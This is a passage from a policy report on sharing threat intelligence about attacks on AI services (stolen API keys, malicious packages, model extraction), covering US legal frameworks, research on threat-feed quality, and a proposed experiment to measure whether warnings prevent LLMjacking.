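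Anonymity should encourage victims to report, but it makes it harder for recipients to tell whether two reports describe the same incident. MITRE's *Secure AI v2* (2025) set out a plan to speed up incident sharing. When Cunningham and Dotter reviewed the programme's achievements in May 2026, they counted its additions to the public ATLAS catalogue but did not say how many incidents had been shared.

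The American government has several schemes for sharing warnings, but the one most relevant to attacks on AI services doesn't exist yet. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Organisations in banking, health care and other sectors already use such centres to warn one another. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber director. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date.

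In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the centre for technology companies, proposes using existing centres instead of creating a new one. Their members already trust one another, and much of what they would exchange, such as stolen credentials and malicious packages, isn't specific to AI. A new centre would make more sense for material that a bank's security team can't easily judge, such as a suspicious set of model weights.

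Until there is an AI-ISAC, companies can use a playbook that CISA (2025) published in January for its public-private partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. The playbook explains how partners can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which legal protections apply, and what CISA does with a report. CISA's position has since become less clear. Geller (2026) found that the agency was missing from public discussion of President Trump's new AI task force, and quoted experts who thought the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA.

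Since July 2026, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle has handled software flaws that AI models discover. Government and industry engineers check the flaws, decide which matter most and fix them, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that the engineers pass validated flaws to software makers through an existing disclosure system at Carnegie Mellon University. An AI service would benefit if a flaw were in its gateway, but the clearinghouse wasn't designed to circulate stolen keys or injection text.

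### What the law allows

American companies that exchange warnings rely largely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets them share threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the government, protects them from liability for doing so, and exempts these exchanges from competition law. It also requires companies to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. This is simple for a file hash but much harder for a set of prompts, because a thief's session may include the names and documents of the thief's targets.

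The law's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer product's terms of service. This could matter for model extraction, because some copiers may only have trained a model on answers they paid for. Providers have a stronger legal basis for sharing evidence of stolen credentials or attempts to expose hidden reasoning.

The protections may also lapse. Congress has extended the law several times since its original expiry date in September 2025, and it now runs until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a defence bill that has passed the House and would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. On 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), Trump's task force discussed ways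 to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it adopted no rule.

Companies can also lose legal protection when a forum's charter changes. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new federal council lacks the liability protections of the one it replaced. Those protections had let executives discuss incidents without exposing themselves to regulators or competition lawsuits. The Frontier Model Forum worries that companies would tell each other less if sharing a near miss automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator.

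Competition law is a bigger obstacle to agreements that go beyond security. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began working together on a safety framework in 2026, lawyers warned that coordination between the leading laboratories might illegally restrict output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive suggested an exemption, while OpenAI's policy chief thought none was necessary. Sharing a list of malicious addresses does not restrict anyone's output, so it should be much easier to defend than an agreement to slow development.

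### How good ordinary threat feeds are

None of these schemes publishes figures on the quality of the warnings it passes on. Researchers have measured the quality of ordinary threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators, with discouraging results.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared 47 feeds of network addresses and eight of file hashes. Most indicators appeared in only one feed. They checked coverage with a network telescope, a large block of unused addresses monitored for scans. All the feeds of scanning addresses combined contained only a small fraction of the scanners the telescope recorded.

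Expensive feeds overlapped just as little. In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared the indicators of two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was between 2.5% and 4.0%. When both vendors did list the same indicator, one listed it on average a month after the other.

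Little overlap between two vendors' feeds might mean that each vendor sees a different small part of what attackers do. It might also mean that many of the indicators are wrong, since two vendors are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Customers would benefit from buying both feeds in the first case, but would mostly get more false alarms in the second.

Free feeds also tend to list threats late. Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020), in *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*, followed 17 open feeds for 14 months and found that most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before they were listed. Blocking the listed addresses could also cut off many innocent sites and users.

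Sharing on a larger scale doesn't necessarily solve these problems. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied a volunteer coalition of more than 4,000 people who collected malicious domains during the Covid-19 pandemic. Most of the coalition's list came from existing industry sources, and its strict automatic checks rejected many domains that members had submitted. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the listed domains related to Covid-19, the specialised subject that members had joined to work on. The coalition added most on this subject, because existing systems already covered just 25.1% of those domains when it listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list.

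That last finding is encouraging for a specialised exchange on attacks against AI, but the findings on delay are discouraging. Jet Night's supplier of stolen keys ran up nearly $1 million in charges in under eight hours, so an address that reached a feed 20 days later would not have helped the victim. Delay matters less for a malicious model file that stays on a sharing site for months, or for a technique that attackers keep using. An AI exchange should therefore deliver keys and addresses within minutes, if it handles them at all, and can take more care over files and techniques.

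Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues interviewed 14 customers, all security professionals, who cared less about coverage than the researchers had expected. They mainly wanted intelligence that saved their analysts' time. For a small company that runs one AI gateway, a single warning that its own key is for sale may be more useful than a million addresses.

### Bans, blocks and prevented harm

Companies that act on threat intelligence usually report what they did, such as closing accounts or blocking files, but this doesn't show how much harm they prevented. The number of banned accounts can rise because bans don't work. If an attacker replaces each account within an hour, a company can ban the same person every day and report 30 bans a month.

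The zero-day exploit that Google found in May 2026, apparently written with an AI model's help, is a better case. Criminals had planned to use it against many organisations at once. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned the maker of the vulnerable software, and says this "may have prevented its use". The caution is appropriate because the exploit bypassed only the second proof of identity. The criminals would still have needed a valid password for every account, so the plan might have failed anyway. This is decent evidence that a warning can stop an attack, though the target was an ordinary administration tool, not an AI service.

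Google also disabled the infrastructure behind PROMPTSPY, malware that uses Gemini to operate a victim's Android phone. Its developers had prepared for this and can send it new Gemini keys and server addresses while it is running, so losing one key is only a minor setback. Jet Night's outages suggest that revoking stolen keys disrupts a reseller more, but the service came back each time.

Google Threat Intelligence Group says it uses what it learns from attackers to improve both Gemini and the classifiers that detect misuse, but it publishes no rates from before and after a change. A fair test would run the old and new classifiers on harmless requests and on attacks collected after the new classifier was finished, then compare how many attacks each caught and how many harmless requests each blocked.

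The effect of removing a malicious package is the easiest to measure, because nobody can install it from the repository afterwards. Users downloaded the March versions of LiteLLM about 119,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes, or roughly 47,000 times an hour. At that rate, a warning that reached PyPI an hour earlier would have prevented some 47,000 downloads, though it would have protected far fewer organisations.

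### Experiments with warnings

Researchers have tested warnings about ordinary security problems by sending them to some people and not to others. Vasek and Moore did this for websites that were spreading malware in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012). After 16 days, 62% of the sites sent a detailed notice were clean, compared with 45% of those sent none. A notice with few details worked about as well as no notice.

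Durumeric and colleagues (2014) ran a larger experiment after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. As *The Matter of Heartbleed* reports, they contacted the operators of about 150,000 vulnerable machines, some earlier than others. Operators who had received a warning fixed the flaw nearly 50% more often than those who had not yet received one.

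Both experiments show that warnings change what defenders do, but not that they prevent harm. A cleaned website may be infected again, and a patched server might never have been attacked anyway. The effect also depends on who receives the warning. The operator of an AI gateway can close an open port in a minute, while a company that finds a malicious package deep inside its product may need weeks to remove it.

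In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues looked at harm more directly by comparing five years of denial-of-service attack records with the dates of police action against websites that sell such attacks. These attacks overload a target with traffic. Closing individual sites reduced attacks only briefly, but a coordinated FBI operation in December 2018 reduced them by about a third for at least ten weeks. The study covered police action rather than warnings, but its method would suit LLMjacking if providers published weekly totals of misused keys.

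### A test for AI services

A large cloud company could test whether warnings prevent LLMjacking, because it can see both its customers' exposed gateways and the misuse of their keys. Suppose it finds 2,000 exposed gateways. It randomly picks 1,000 and warns their owners immediately, then warns the owners of the other 1,000 two weeks later. This needn't delay the warnings much if the company can't contact everybody on the same day anyway. Staff who don't know which owners have been warned then count the thefts in each group during those two weeks.

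If thieves would normally rob 4% of the gateways in that time and the warning halves the risk, there would be about 40 thefts in the unwarned group and 20 in the warned group. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. If the normal rate were only 0.4%, there would be about four thefts and two, a difference chance could easily produce, and the company would need many more gateways or a longer wait. Nobody has published the normal rate, so the company would first have to run a small pilot to estimate it.

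The comparison could still exaggerate the benefit if thieves move on to easier targets. Suppose there are 100 gateways and a thief needs ten keys. If the company warns 50 owners and they all secure their gateways, the thief can take ten keys from the other 50. The experiment would show no thefts among the warned owners and ten among the unwarned, even though ten owners would also have lost their keys without any warnings.

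To test whether warnings only move attacks to other owners, the company could warn 80% of owners in some regions and 20% in others, then compare the total thefts in each region. Equal totals would suggest that the warnings had only moved the attacks. Thieves who scan the whole internet can also move between regions, so the company would need to track total thefts across all regions too.

The Frontier Model Forum's members could collect simpler evidence without an experiment. Each time a member receives an indicator, it could record whether the indicator matched anything in its logs, whether the member had already found the attacker, and how much the attacker had done by then. A warning probably prevented something if it led the member to an unknown account on the account's first day, but even an accurate warning prevented nothing if the member had banned the account a month earlier.
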